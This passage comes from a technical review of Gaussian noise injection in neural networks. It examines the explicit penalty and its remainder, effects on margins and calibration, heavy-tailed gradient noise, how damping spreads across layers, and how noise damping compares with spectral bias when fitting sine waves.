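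A further difficulty is that the theorem doesn't apply to J_1 when the hidden activations have no density. A network with one input and 256 hidden units, for example, maps the data to a curve in 256-dimensional space, and a curve has no volume there, however many training points there are. The penalty ‖J_1‖² can still be averaged over the activations that occur, but it includes the slopes in directions that leave the curve. Hidden noise pushes activations off the curve, where clean data never produce any. A low penalty on J_1 therefore describes how the later layers respond to inputs that the earlier layers mostly don't produce.

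### Is the remainder small?

To measure the remainder, Camuto and colleagues averaged the noisy loss over 1,000 noise draws and subtracted the clean loss and R. Their networks had six layers of 256 units, with the same noise variance in every layer, either 0.1, 0.25, 1 or 4. For 250 random initialisations, each evaluated on a batch of 32 examples, R was always larger than the remainder. This held for both CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, and a regression data set of Boston house prices. In ten networks tracked over the first 100 training steps, the absolute size of the remainder stayed below R.

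A reviewer of Camuto and colleagues' submission doubted that a variance of 0.1 was small enough to ignore the higher-order terms, since each layer can compound the errors of the layers before it. Camuto and colleagues replied with a plot of the error term, and the reviewer changed the recommendation to accept. More surprisingly, R also dominates at a variance of 4, where the noise has a standard deviation of 2. A single ReLU unit suggests why. If its clean inputs are positive as often as negative, R gives a mean squared change in output of ½σ². When the noise is much wider than the inputs, the true value is also about ½σ², because about half of the draws switch the unit off and the rest pass through. The linear approximation is therefore about right on average, even though it is wrong for many individual draws.

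Still, requiring the remainder to be smaller than R is a weak test, because training follows the gradient of the loss, not its size. For the five-cycle sine wave with σ = 0.01, noisy training produces a height of 0.952, where the remainder is only 2.5% of R. Training with R alone gives a height of 0.910, so leaving out the remainder nearly doubles the damping. The timing of the test also favours R, because Camuto and colleagues measured the remainder at initialisation and just after it, when, according to the theory they cite, wide networks behave almost linearly.

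Training one network with the noise and another with R is a more direct test. Camuto and colleagues did this on SVHN, a set of photographs of house numbers, for convolutional networks and four-layer fully connected networks, using a noise variance of 0.1. The test losses of the two versions followed nearly the same curve, clearly apart from that of the network trained with neither. The paper reports the same result on CIFAR-10 and on the house prices. In small networks with two layers of 32 units each, Camuto and colleagues also tracked the trace of the Hessian, which is the sum of the second derivatives of the loss with respect to each weight and a rough indicator of where training has reached in the space of weights. The trace was almost identical for the noise and for R, and both kept it lower than in the baseline, except on CIFAR-10.

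One reviewer pointed out that noise and R may look alike because any sensible regulariser has these effects. The experiments can't exclude this, since the only other network in the comparison had no regularisation. A network with well-chosen weight decay would have helped. Another reviewer noted that a rising Hessian trace in the baseline is typical of small learning rates, and asked whether a larger rate would remove the difference. The networks were also small by 2020 standards. The convolutional ones had two hidden layers, with 32 and 128 filters.

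Later experiments on related penalties don't settle whether R describes the effect of the noise. *Low Rank Gradients and Where to Find Them* (2025) finds that input noise and a Jacobian penalty change a network's gradients in different ways, but its Jacobian is the derivative with respect to the inner weights, not the inputs. In *DREG*, Martnishn (2026) tested a penalty on the Jacobian of each layer's output with respect to that layer's input, in 960 training runs of small fully connected networks on eight data sets. The average test accuracy was 76.70% with this penalty, 76.55% with dropout, 76.36% with a penalty on the gradient of the loss with respect to the network's input, and 76.27% without regularisation. The advantage over dropout was not statistically significant. Penalising the layers separately may thus help slightly more than penalising the input gradient. But a layer's own Jacobian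 is not J_k, which also includes all the later layers, and Martnishn didn't compare the penalty with adding noise to the activations during training.

### Margins and calibration

A classifier's margin at a point is the distance from that point to the nearest input that the classifier would label differently. Camuto and colleagues use a bound from Jakubovitz and Giryes (2018), according to which, to first order, the margin is at least

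(highest score − second-highest score) / (√2 ‖J_0‖).

The bound holds because the gap between two scores can't change faster than √2‖J_0‖ per unit of distance. With a gap of 3 and ‖J_0‖ = 2, the margin is at least about 1.06. Since noise reduces the Jacobian, Camuto and colleagues conclude that it enlarges the margin.

The argument is incomplete, because the noise may reduce the gap as well. Halving every score reduces the gap to 1.5 and ‖J_0‖ to 1, but the bound is still 1.06, and the classifier's decisions and margin don't change. One of the reviewers also found the reasoning from regularisation to margins incomplete. Camuto and colleagues do show that ‖J_0‖ is smallest in networks with noise in every layer, larger with noise on the input only, and larger again with none, but this doesn't show whether the noise increases the margin or only shrinks the scores.

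Their other experiment gives better evidence because it measures accuracy, which depends only on which score is highest. They added Gaussian noise of increasing strength to the test images of CIFAR-10 and SVHN. On both datasets, two-layer networks lost accuracy most slowly if they had trained with noise in every layer or with R. Networks trained with noise on the input only lost accuracy faster. This is good evidence that training with noise in every layer or with R produces networks that tolerate Gaussian noise. It doesn't establish that hidden noise is better than input noise, because each layer received noise of variance 0.1, so the network with noise in every layer received more noise in total. Stronger input noise might have done as well.

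A classifier is well calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy. If it assigns a probability of 0.9 to each of 100 predictions, about 90 of them should be right. The expected calibration error sorts predictions into groups by confidence and averages the difference between confidence and accuracy, weighting each group by its share of the predictions. A group with confidence 0.9 and accuracy 0.8 contributes 0.1 times its share. A low error doesn't mean the predictions are useful, since Camuto and colleagues note that random guessing with matching low confidence would score almost perfectly.

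Camuto and colleagues found a lower calibration error with noise than without it, for fully connected and convolutional networks on SVHN and CIFAR-10. The noisy networks spread their probability over more classes, while the baselines were very often almost certain. Networks trained with the penalty R showed some of the improvement but not all of it. Their explanation is indirect. Low-frequency functions have small Jacobians, which indicate low model capacity, and earlier work had linked low capacity to good calibration. A simpler explanation is that the penalty flattens the scores, which makes the probabilities less extreme. That improves calibration if the model was overconfident and worsens it otherwise.

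*Navigating Noise* (Ferianc, Bohdal and colleagues, 2023), a broader comparison, supports this reading. It tested many kinds of noise on image, text and tabular data, first tuning the learning rate and weight decay of a network without noise and then giving each kind of noise 50 tuning trials. On CIFAR-10, Gaussian noise on the activations worsened calibration, and on corrupted test images it did so by a few percentage points. Gaussian noise was most useful in regression on tabular data, where adding it to the weights, activations or inputs improved both error and uncertainty estimates. The contrast with the 2020 result could come from the larger residual networks used for images, or from the tuned baseline, which left less overconfidence to remove. Noise in the hidden layers therefore does not improve calibration in general.

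### What the leftover randomness does

R and the remainder both belong to the explicit effect. Camuto, Wang and colleagues (2021) studied the implicit effect in *Asymmetric Heavy Tails and Implicit Bias in Gaussian Noise Injections*. They conclude that it harms training by making the gradients skewed (deviations are larger in one direction) and heavy-tailed (very large deviations are far more common than under a Gaussian).

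The linear model f(x) = wx from the first section already shows how Gaussian noise can produce such gradients. The gradient with respect to w is (w(x + n) − y)(x + n), in which n appears twice. Its deviation from the average is

(2wx − y)n + w(n² − σ²).

The first part is Gaussian, but the second contains a squared Gaussian, which has a long tail on one side only. With w = 0.6, x = 2 and y = 1, the deviation is 1.4n + 0.6(n² − σ²). Its skewness is 0.26 at σ = 0.1 and 2.0 at σ = 1, compared with zero for any symmetric distribution and 2 for an exponential one. In a deep network, the gradient of a weight is similarly a product of a noisy activation from the forward pass and a noisy error signal from the backward pass. Camuto and colleagues prove that with additive noise the activations have Gaussian tails and the gradient's tails are no heavier than exponential. With multiplicative noise the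 tails can be heavier, increasingly so with depth.

They attribute the skew to the activation functions because it disappeared in a network without any. But the linear model has no activation function either, and its gradient is skewed. The results probably disagree because their plots pool the gradients of all the weights in a layer at initialisation. In the linear model, the skew has the same sign as w, and initial weights are as often positive as negative, so the skews would cancel in the pooled plot.

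Pooling gradient noise across weights can also make it look heavy-tailed when the noise for each weight is Gaussian. Suppose the standard deviation is 1 for 99% of the weights and 10 for the rest. The pooled values then have a kurtosis, a measure of how heavy the tails are, of about 76, compared with 3 for a Gaussian. Camuto and colleagues model the pooled noise with an α-stable distribution, a family that includes the Gaussian at tail index α = 2 and has infinite variance below 2. This model goes well beyond their theorem, since a variable with exponential tails has a finite variance, and the average of many independent ones approaches a Gaussian.

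Şimşekli, Sagun and Gürbüzbalaban (2019) proposed the model in *A Tail-Index Analysis of Stochastic Gradient Noise in Deep Neural Networks* for the randomness that comes from training on small batches, without injected noise. Other researchers have disputed that use of it. Xie, Tang and colleagues (2022), in *On the Overlooked Structure of Stochastic Gradients*, tested the gradients of a small convolutional network on CIFAR-10 in two ways. The gradients of all 62,006 weights at one step passed a test for a power law at 81.8% of steps. The gradients of one weight over many steps passed a test for a Gaussian for 66.8% of the weights, and passed the power-law test for none. *Eliminating Sharp Minima from SGD with Truncated Heavy-tailed Noise* (2021) estimated the tails of gradient noise with four methods and found them lighter than any power law. *Revisiting the Characteristics of Stochastic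 Gradient Noise and Dynamics* (2021) found that gradient noise in AlexNet, an image classifier, was bounded and mostly as light-tailed as a Gaussian.

None of these tests used injected noise, so they don't directly contradict the 2021 measurements. They do make it doubtful that a distribution fitted across weights describes how each weight's gradient varies over time, which is what affects training.

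In the 2021 paper's best experiment, which doesn't depend on the model, Camuto and colleagues trained four-layer networks on a sum of sine waves. They used the whole data set at every step so that the injected noise was the only randomness. One version used a single noise draw per step, and the other averaged the loss over 16 draws. As we saw for the sine wave, averaging losses rather than predictions reduces the randomness without changing the explicit effect. The version with 16 draws reached a lower training loss, and the loss kept improving gradually as the number of draws rose, so the randomness slowed or limited the fit.

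To test whether the shape of the noise was responsible, they then added artificial noise to the gradients of the 16-draw version. Noise from the fitted α-stable distribution reproduced the training curve of the single-draw version, but noise from a fitted Gaussian did less damage. This supports their account, but the Gaussian noise had the same variance for every weight, so the comparison can't separate the effect of the noise's shape from the effect of its unequal distribution over the weights. Gaussian noise with a separate variance for each weight would be a better control.

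Camuto and colleagues also offer a theoretical reason for the damage, which is that heavy-tailed and skewed noise may keep the weights away from the minima of the loss most of the time. In a simulation with one weight and minima at −1 and 1, strongly heavy-tailed noise shifted the most visited values, and skew shifted them further. Their theorem for the general case gives an upper bound on the error, with a term inversely proportional to a truncation parameter K. Ordinary training corresponds to K = 0, where the bound is infinite, so the theorem allows a large error but doesn't prove that there is one.

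The most quoted test result is that convolutional networks trained with R and no noise consistently had a lower test loss on SVHN and CIFAR-10 than those trained with noise of variance 0.1. This is hard to reconcile with the 2020 paper, which reported nearly identical test-loss curves for the same type of network, noise variance and data. The learning rate was 0.001 in 2020 and 0.0003 in 2021, which may explain part of the difference. The comparison also can't isolate the effect of the randomness, because R leaves out the remainder as well. For the sine wave, R damps about twice as much as the noise, so a network that benefits from more damping will do better with R even if the randomness is harmless.

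Comparing different numbers of draws avoids this problem. Camuto and colleagues did this on SVHN with multiplicative noise in two-layer fully connected networks. As they raised the noise variance, the fitted gradient noise became more skewed and heavier-tailed, and networks that averaged over more draws began to have lower test loss than those that averaged over fewer. Averaging several draws per step may therefore be worth the extra computation when the injected noise is strong.

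## Does the damping reach the hidden layers?

Each layer of a deep network is a function of the previous layer's activations, and input noise can damp the function from x to the output without damping any particular layer. Suppose network A computes h = x in its first half and sin(10h) in its second, while network B computes h = 10x and then sin(h). Both compute sin(10x), so input noise with σ = 0.1 gives both the same gain, exp(−0.5) ≈ 0.61. But as a function of h, the second half has frequency 10 in A and frequency 1 in B, so noise of the same size on h gives a gain of 0.61 in A and 0.995 in B. A layer's frequency depends on the scale of its activations, and training can change that scale without changing what the network computes.

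### Noise on the input only

Let M_k be the Jacobian of layer k's activations with respect to those of the layer before it. By the chain rule, the Jacobian of the whole network is the product

J_0 = M_L ⋯ M_2 M_1,

and the gradient penalty from input noise is ½σ₀²‖J_0‖². If we double M_1 and halve M_2, the penalty stays the same. In a ReLU network we can do this one unit at a time, by multiplying a unit's incoming weights and bias by any positive number and dividing its outgoing weights by the same number. *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds* (2025) describes this symmetry for general ReLU networks, including those with pooling and skip connections.

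This conclusion holds without the small-noise approximation. When noise is added only to the input, the noisy loss is an average of losses at f(x + n), so it depends on the weights only through f. Two networks that compute the same function therefore have the same noisy loss at every noise level.

The product also includes the pattern of ReLU units that are switched on. Because of this, the Jacobian penalty of a ReLU network can be larger than that of the linear network with the same weights, although Camuto and colleagues state in their appendix that it is smaller. For example, two hidden units with incoming weights 1 and −1 and outgoing weights 1 and 1 compute |x|, which has slope 1 or −1 everywhere except at zero. Without the ReLUs, the same weights compute x − x = 0, so the linear network's penalty is zero while the ReLU network's is positive. The product of the separate layers' norms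 is a valid upper bound, but it can be far too large.

Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, worked out the freedom of the hidden layer exactly for networks with two layers of weights and no activation function, f(x) = W₂W₁x. Here we can do more than rescale units. Replacing W₁ by QW₁ and W₂ by W₂Q⁻¹, for any invertible matrix Q, mixes the hidden units in any way we like and leaves the function unchanged. Braun and colleagues considered all the weights that minimise the clean training error and calculated their expected loss under input noise. The result is the ridge penalty from linear regression plus a constant:

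½σ²‖W₂W₁‖² + a constant.

The best weights are those with the smallest overall product, W₂W₁, but many different hidden layers give this product, and the noise does not favour any of them. Braun and colleagues illustrated this freedom by finding weights for which the hidden activations of the training items, plotted as points, form the outline of an elephant. Their theorem covers only weights that fit the clean data as well as possible, whereas noisy training gives a smaller slope but a worse fit. The hidden layer is still just as unconstrained under noisy training, because the noisy loss depends only on W₂W₁.

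They then tested ReLU networks with 1,024 hidden units on MNIST digits, using eight random initialisations. They changed each trained network in four ways that preserve its outputs on the data: rescaling units, adding units with no outgoing weight, duplicating units and halving their outgoing weights, and changing the input weights along directions in which the training images never vary. Input noise raised the test error only after the last change, the only one that alters the function away from the data.

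The scale of the hidden layer still affects learning. In the network f(x) = w₂w₁x, the gradient for w₁ is proportional to w₂, and the gradient for w₂ is proportional to w₁. The two gradients are equal when w₁ = w₂ = 1, but when w₁ = 10 and w₂ = 0.1 the gradient for w₂ is 100 times the gradient for w₁. *Hidden Gauge Controls Feature Specialization in ReLU Networks* (2026) proves the corresponding statement for a unit in a ReLU network of any depth without normalisation layers. *Path-conditioned training* (2026) rescales the starting weights without changing the function, and reports that this alone can improve training considerably on some data sets. Input noise therefore leaves the scale of each layer to the starting weights and the optimiser.

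### The counting argument for noise in every layer

With noise in every layer, the penalty is again ½Σσ_k²‖J_k‖². Camuto and colleagues point out that layer k's Jacobian, M_k, is a factor of J_0 through J_{k−1}, so the sum penalises it k times. They conclude that M_k should shrink as k increases, and therefore that each layer should learn a lower-frequency function than the one before it.

The count is right, but the k penalties aren't equal, because M_k is multiplied by different matrices in each. With three layers of one linear unit each and the same noise variance σ² everywhere, the penalty is

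½σ²(w₁²w₂²w₃² + w₂²w₃² + w₃²).

At (1, 1, 1) the penalty is 1.5σ². Cutting w₃ by 10% reduces all three terms and lowers the penalty to 1.215σ², while cutting w₁ by 10% reduces only one term and lowers it to 1.405σ². The counting argument therefore holds for proportional changes in the weights.

Camuto and colleagues tested the prediction on ReLU networks with six layers of 256 units, trained to fit a sum of sine waves. In each square weight matrix, they set the weights of inactive units to zero and measured the squared norm of the result, which for a ReLU layer is the squared size of M_k. The norms fell steadily from the early layers to the late ones when noise was added to every layer, but showed no such trend without noise.

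They also measured the trace of each weight matrix, the sum of its diagonal entries, as a rough indicator of how many weights are negative. Negative weights tend to switch off units in a hidden ReLU layer because the layer's inputs are never negative. The trace also fell with depth, but this is weaker evidence because the diagonal holds only 256 of the 65,536 weights, and renumbering the hidden units changes the trace without changing the function.

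### A smaller late layer in an unchanged function

The norms fit the counting argument, but they don't show that the late layers, or the whole network, became smoother. The loophole in the network with one hidden unit is the reason. For two linear units, the penalty is

½(σ₀²w₁²w₂² + σ₁²w₂²).

With σ₀ = σ₁ = σ, the penalty is σ² for the weights (1, 1) and 0.505σ² for the weights (10, 0.1). The second layer is one tenth as steep in the network with the smaller penalty, but both networks compute f(x) = x.

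Gradient descent does move weights in this direction. Suppose we rescale one ReLU unit in layer k. The clean loss doesn't change, nor do the penalties from noise at other layers, so only the noise at layer k can favour one scale over another. For a ReLU network without biases, trained in very small steps, this leads to

d/dt ( ‖W_k‖² − ‖W_{k+1}‖² ) = 2σ_k²‖J_k‖²,

where W_k is the weight matrix leading into layer k, ‖J_k‖² is averaged over the data, and t is the number of steps times the learning rate. The right-hand side is never negative, so with noise in every layer each weight matrix shrinks relative to the one before it. If there is noise only on the input, or no noise at all, the right-hand side is zero for every hidden layer and the differences between the layers stay as they were at the start. These are the two patterns that Camuto and colleagues found, and the formula produces them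 by moving scale between layers, whether or not the function becomes smoother.

The weights move slowly. In the two-unit example with σ² = 0.1, suppose the data keep the product of the weights at 1. Starting from (1, 1), the weights reach about (2.5, 0.40) at t = 100, which is 100,000 steps at a learning rate of 0.001. By then the penalty from the hidden noise has fallen from 0.05 to about 0.008.

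Camuto and colleagues found smaller input Jacobians in networks with noise in every layer, which is direct evidence about the whole function. They explain this by arguing that, because ‖J_0‖ is at most ‖J_k‖ times the norm of the Jacobian from the input to layer k, shrinking these factors should shrink ‖J_0‖. But the bound can fall without ‖J_0‖ falling. In the two-unit example even the bound stays the same, because one factor falls from 1 to 0.1 while the other rises from 1 to 10.

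The result makes more sense if scale can't move freely between the layers, or hasn't had time to. Suppose we fit f(x) = px, where p is the product of two weights, to the target y = x, with inputs of mean square 1 and noise variance σ² = 0.1. Noise on the input alone gives p = 0.909. Adding the same noise to the hidden unit gives p = 0.864 if the two weights must stay equal, but still 0.909 if scale can move without limit. Real training should fall somewhere in between, so hidden noise should damp the whole function a little more. Stronger input noise also damps it more. A variance of 0.2 on the input and none on the hidden unit gives p = 0.833, so the extra noise alone could explain the smaller Jacobians.

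### Weight decay, noisy weights and normalisation

Weight decay makes large early weights expensive. If we add ½λ(w₁² + w₂²) to the loss, with λ now the strength of the weight decay, and hold the product of the weights fixed, the cheapest split has

w₁/w₂ = √(1 + σ₁²/λ).

With input noise only, σ₁ is zero and weight decay makes the two weights equal, whereas the noise alone does not determine their ratio. With hidden noise of variance 0.1 and λ = 0.0005, a common setting, the first weight is about 14 times the second, and the weights for f(x) = x are about (3.8, 0.27). Weight decay stops the first weight from growing forever but leaves the second layer much less steep than the first.

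Weight decay also makes the hidden noise damp the slope of the whole network, though far less than the noise variance would suggest. The smallest penalty for a network with slope p, over all ways of splitting the slope between the layers, is √(λ(λ + σ₁²)) |p|. This is 0.0071|p| with the hidden noise and 0.0005|p| without it. The input noise adds a penalty of 0.05p², so at p = 1 the hidden noise and weight decay together add about a seventh as much again.

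Noise on the weights themselves has a different effect from noise on the activations. For the two-layer linear network, Braun and colleagues find that its expected cost, with suitably scaled variances, is proportional to

‖W₁X‖² + ‖W₂‖² + a constant,

where X holds the training inputs, so that W₁X holds the hidden activations. Noise in W₁ reaches the hidden layer as random additions to the activations and so penalises W₂, just as activation noise does. Noise in W₂ is multiplied by the activations, so it penalises large ones and closes the loophole. For inputs of mean square 1 and weight noise of variance s², the weights (1, 1) cost s² and (10, 0.1) cost about 50s², apart from the constant.

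Braun and colleagues prove that the solutions with the smallest penalty all have the same hidden layer up to rotation and reflection. They prove a similar result for noise on both the inputs and the weights when the inputs are uncorrelated and have unit variance. In their MNIST networks, weight noise raised the test error faster after they rescaled units or added spare ones, even though the function was the same. The formula applies only to two-layer networks. *Explicit Regularization in Overparametrized Models via Noise Injection* (2022) expands the output of deeper networks with noise in every weight matrix and obtains terms in every even power of the noise level, up to twice the number of matrices.

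Normalisation layers rescale activations to a standard spread, so making the incoming weights ten times larger leaves the normalised activations unchanged. If noise is added before normalisation, the network can still grow these weights to make the noise small relative to the signal. This doesn't work for noise added after normalisation, because the signal there always has the same size.

*On the Importance of Gaussianizing Representations* uses the second arrangement. Its method normalises the activations, transforms them to look more Gaussian, and then adds Gaussian noise in proportion to each channel's average deviation from its mean. A learned scale then multiplies the signal and the noise alike, so neither the weights before the noise nor the scale after it can change the ratio of signal to noise. But the feed-forward block of a transformer, the architecture of most language models,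 usually has no normalisation between its two weight matrices, so the rescaling is still possible there if the block's units are ReLUs.

### How noise travels through the layers

The penalty describes how the output responds to noise at each layer. A separate line of work follows the noise forward and measures how much of it remains further on. Pretorius, Van Biljon and colleagues (2018), in *Critical initialisation for deep signal propagation in noisy rectifier neural networks*, did this for wide ReLU networks with random weights, before any training. Let q be the mean square of a layer's values before the ReLU. Adding noise of variance σ² to the input of every layer gives

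q_l = σ_w² (q_{l−1}/2 + σ²),

where σ_w² sets the size of the random weights, and the ½ is there because the ReLU discards half of the mean square. The usual choice is σ_w² = 2, which keeps q constant without noise. With noise, q grows by 2σ² at each layer. If the input has mean square 1 and σ² = 0.1, the noise accounts for two thirds of the total by the twentieth layer. Noise on the input only adds to q once, and its share then stays the same.

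Pretorius and colleagues conclude that no choice of random weights keeps the signal stable under additive noise. The recursion converges for smaller weights. If σ_w² = 1, for example, q settles at 2σ², but the input's contribution halves at every layer, so q eventually consists almost entirely of noise. Multiplicative noise is easier to accommodate because it scales with the signal. If its standard deviation is s, weights with σ_w² = 2/(1 + s²) keep q constant.

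They also followed the correlation between the activations for two different inputs, which shows whether later layers still separate the inputs. Their formula for a network without noise lets us compare how a small disturbance and a real difference between inputs change with depth. If one input is a copy of another plus a random vector a tenth as long, the difference is still about 9% of the activations' size after ten random ReLU layers. Two inputs with a correlation of zero have activations with a correlation of 0.87 by then. The random network therefore preserves small differences while shrinking large ones, which is the opposite of what one would want.

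Noise in every layer also limits how deep a network can be trained. With multiplicative noise of standard deviation 0.25, the correlation between any two inputs tends to about 0.72 with depth, and the remaining information about how similar they were shrinks by a factor of e ≈ 2.7 about every three layers. Stronger noise makes this information shrink faster. Experiments on MNIST and CIFAR-10 supported the predicted depth limit.

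Arora, Ge and colleagues (2018), in *Stronger generalization bounds for deep nets via a compression approach*, trained VGG-19, a 19-layer convolutional network, on CIFAR-10. They then added a Gaussian noise vector to the input of a single layer, 10% as long as that input, and measured the relative error in all the layers above. The error fell rapidly from layer to layer, wherever they had added the noise.

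Their explanation starts with how a single matrix can shrink noise relative to the signal. Gaussian noise spreads evenly over all directions, while real activations may lie mostly along the directions that the matrix stretches most. For example, suppose a matrix with 256 inputs stretches one direction by 10 and leaves the other 255 unchanged. If the signal lies along the stretched direction, noise at 10% of the signal's size falls to about 1.2%. If the signal lies along one of the others, the noise rises to about 12%. Arora and colleagues found that training greatly improved the alignment between activations and the most stretched directions, especially from the eighth layer upwards. The alignment was weaker in a network that had learned randomly shuffled labels and did not generalise.

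A layer can have this kind of stability without having a small Jacobian. The matrix in the example has a squared norm of 355, compared with 256 for the identity matrix, so the gradient penalty would be lower for the identity, even though the identity passes on all of the 10% noise. A layer can suppress noise relative to the signal by being steep in the signal's direction. VGG-19 acquired this property without Gaussian noise in training, so noise fading in a network's later layers doesn't mean that noise injection smoothed them.

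### Evidence from modern architectures

Haris, Zhang and Yoshida (2026), in *Noise Stability of Transformer Models*, extended the forward analysis to transformers. They measure stability as the average product of a layer's outputs on two correlated random inputs. For an idealised attention layer with large activations, stability is proportional to the correlation of the inputs, so the layer passes noise on without amplifying or suppressing it. With random, unstructured attention weights, noise can also change which token each position attends to, and stability falls further.

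Haris and colleagues predict that the correlation settles near 0.21 in a stack of ReLU layers, instead of rising towards 1 as it does in the work of Pretorius and colleagues. The two formulas differ by a factor of two because Haris and colleagues feed the average product of the outputs into the next layer as if it were a correlation, although the ReLU has halved the mean square. An input compared with itself would then have a correlation of only ½ after one layer. Normalising the activations removes the discrepancy. The theory of Haris and colleagues leaves out layer normalisation and residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output, but their experiments include both.

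Those experiments trained small transformers with a term that rewards similar outputs for a sequence and a randomly altered copy of it. On addition modulo 113, the networks began to generalise after about 3,300 steps instead of 4,500. On a small collection of Wikipedia text, they reached high validation accuracy in about 75% fewer steps, and their stability stayed high while the ordinary model's fell. This shows that training can make the transformer as a whole less sensitive to noise. But the method replaces tokens with random ones, which is a much larger change than a small Gaussian displacement. The reward also applies only to the final output, whose sensitivity depends on all the layers through the chain rule, so the results don't show which layers changed.

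The largest reported gains in this group come from *On the Importance of Gaussianizing Representations*, in which Eftekhari and Papyan trained each model six times. Compared with ordinary normalisation, the Gaussian transform and noise together raised the accuracy of a vision transformer on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, from 71.5% to 75.3%, and that of an 18-layer residual network on CIFAR-100 from 62.0% to 65.8%. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the noise, and we can't tell from accuracy which layers became smoother.

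The best evidence that noise changes individual layers is still the weight norms from the six-layer ReLU networks, where scale can move freely between layers. Showing that input noise smooths a transformer's hidden layers would require training one with Gaussian noise on the embeddings, the vectors that represent its tokens, and comparing each block's Jacobian with that of a model trained without noise, after dividing by the size of the activations going in and out. Neither set of transformer experiments makes this comparison.

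## Networks fitting sine waves and neural fields: noise damping beside spectral bias

A network trained with input noise may lack a high-frequency component because the noise removed it or because training ended before the network learned it. The second cause, spectral bias, also affects networks trained without noise, so we need to know how strong it is before attributing a missing component to the noise. Targets made of sine waves are useful for this because we can track the amplitude of each wave in the network's output during training.

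### Slow waves first

In *On the Spectral Bias of Neural Networks*, Rahaman, Baratin and colleagues (2018) trained a ReLU network with six layers of 256 units on a sum of ten sine waves with random phases. The waves had frequencies from 5 to 50 cycles, in steps of 5, between x = 0 and x = 1. The training set was 200 evenly spaced points, which gave even the highest-frequency wave four points per cycle. They trained for 80,000 steps and used all 200 points at every step to avoid randomness from batch sampling. Every 100 steps, they took the Fourier transform of the network's output on the same grid and divided each wave's amplitude by its amplitude in the target. On average over ten sets of phases, the low-frequency waves reached their full amplitude before the high-frequency ones.

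In a second version, the heights rose from 0.1 for the slowest wave to 1 for the fastest. The fastest wave then accounted for about 26% of the target's mean square and the slowest for about 0.3%. Fitting the fastest wave first would therefore have lowered the loss the most, but the network still learned the slow waves first.

Rahaman and colleagues explain this with the Fourier transform of a ReLU network, which for a one-dimensional input falls off as 1/k² at high frequency k. The effect of a small change in the weights is at most of order 1/k. Since the weights move at the same speed whatever k is, the error at frequency k can shrink at a rate of order 1/k at most. The constant in this bound depends on the size of the weights. Steep functions need large weights, which take time to grow, and the measured norms of the weight matrices did grow as the network fitted higher-frequency waves.

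They also moved the weights of trained networks a fixed distance in random directions. The high-frequency waves lost amplitude under much smaller disturbances than the low-frequency ones. *Lecture notes on Physics Informed Neural Networks, Neural Operators, and their applications* describes this in terms of volume, with the weights that produce high frequencies filling a vanishingly small part of the space of all weights.

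### A learning rate for each frequency

A training step that reduces the error at a point x′ also changes the output at other points, because all the outputs depend on the same weights. To first order, the change at x is proportional to K(x, x′), the dot product of the gradients of f(x) and f(x′) with respect to the weights. K is called the neural tangent kernel, and in a very wide network it hardly changes during training.

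Now put the inputs evenly on the circle from the earlier sections and suppose that K depends only on the distance between x and x′. Write e(x) for the error f(x) − t(x). Under gradient descent with very small steps,

de/dt = −∫ K(x − x′) e(x′) dx′.

The right-hand side is a convolution, so it multiplies each wave in the error by its own factor, κ(ω), which is the Fourier transform of K. Each wave in the error therefore decays separately, as exp(−κ(ω)t). A wave of height c in the target, which the network initially lacks, has by time t grown to

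c (1 − exp(−κ(ω)t)).

Nearby inputs usually have similar gradients, so K is a smooth bump and κ is smaller for faster waves. The convolution here blurs the error that drives training, which slows the fast waves but doesn't stop them, whereas the convolution in the exact Gaussian filter blurs the target itself. The fraction of its final height that a wave has reached doesn't depend on c, which agrees with the experiment in which the fastest wave was also the tallest.

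With uneven data, the error decays at a separate rate along each eigenfunction of the kernel, and these eigenfunctions are no longer sine waves. *On the Activation Function Dependence of the Spectral Bias of Neural Networks* (2022) defines spectral bias generally as faster decay of the error along the eigenfunctions that vary slowly. The rates also depend on the architecture. For networks with sine activations, *Simple initialization and parametrization of sinusoidal networks via their kernel bandwidth* (2022) finds that the kernel is approximately a low-pass filter with an adjustable bandwidth, so a designer can choose how quickly a network learns fine detail.

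The formula idealises the experiment. The network had 256 units per layer, not infinitely many, and its growing weights changed the kernel during training. It also trained with Adam, which rescales each weight's step by the recent size of its gradients. We can expect the formula to predict the order of learning, but not the exact curves.

### What noise changes and what it leaves alone

Suppose again that the data are unlimited and evenly spread, and write t̄ for the target blurred by the Gaussian. Taking the noisy loss from the section on one sine wave and applying the identity for the average squared distance, we get

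L(f) = ½ ∫ (f(u) − t̄(u))² du + a constant.

The constant is half the variance of the target under the noise, which doesn't involve the model. The noisy loss and the clean loss on the blurred target therefore have the same gradient at every setting of the weights. This holds for any network, wide or narrow. On average, noisy training follows the same path as clean training on a blurred target. (The randomness of the individual draws is still there, and it matters more under Adam, which also reacts to the size of the random part of the gradients.)

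In the kernel picture, we only have to replace c by g(ω)c. The height at time t is

a(ω, t) = g(ω) c (1 − exp(−κ(ω)t)).

Spectral bias determines how fast training converges, through κ, and the noise determines what it converges to, through g. Longer training can therefore compensate for a small κ but not a small g.

For illustration, suppose κ falls as 1/ω², roughly as kernel theory predicts for wide ReLU networks with one input, and is 1 per 1,000 steps for a wave of five cycles. Then κ is 0.04 per 1,000 steps for 25 cycles and 0.01 for 50. The table gives the height of each wave for c = 1, with no noise and with σ = 0.01.

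| Cycles | 10,000 steps, no noise | 10,000 steps, noise | 100,000 steps, no noise | 100,000 steps, noise | 1,000,000 steps, no noise | 1,000,000 steps, noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.000 | 0.952 | 1.000 | 0.952 | 1.000 | 0.952 |
| 25 | 0.330 | 0.096 | 0.982 | 0.286 | 1.000 | 0.291 |
| 50 | 0.095 | 0.001 | 0.632 | 0.005 | 1.000 | 0.007 |

Noise damping can't be told apart from spectral bias at a single point in training. A clean network stopped after about 8,600 steps has a 25-cycle wave of height 0.291, which is also the noisy network's maximum. With more training, the clean network's wave grows to full height, while the noisy network's stays at 0.291.

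The noise doesn't slow convergence. With or without it, the 25-cycle wave reaches half of its final height after about 17,000 steps. Training on averaged predictions, by contrast, reduces the rate of convergence by a factor of g².

Rahaman and colleagues trained the same type of network to tell two classes of MNIST digits apart, after adding a rapidly varying pattern to the targets. The validation error, measured against the original targets, reached its minimum after about 200 steps, when the network had learned the true part of the target and little of the added pattern. It then rose as the network fitted the pattern, while the training loss kept falling. Spectral bias only delayed the overfitting, so the network generalised best if training stopped at the right time. Input noise would have limited the pattern permanently if the pattern varied fast enough compared with 1/σ, but it would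 also have limited any genuine signal of that frequency.

### The sum of sines with noise

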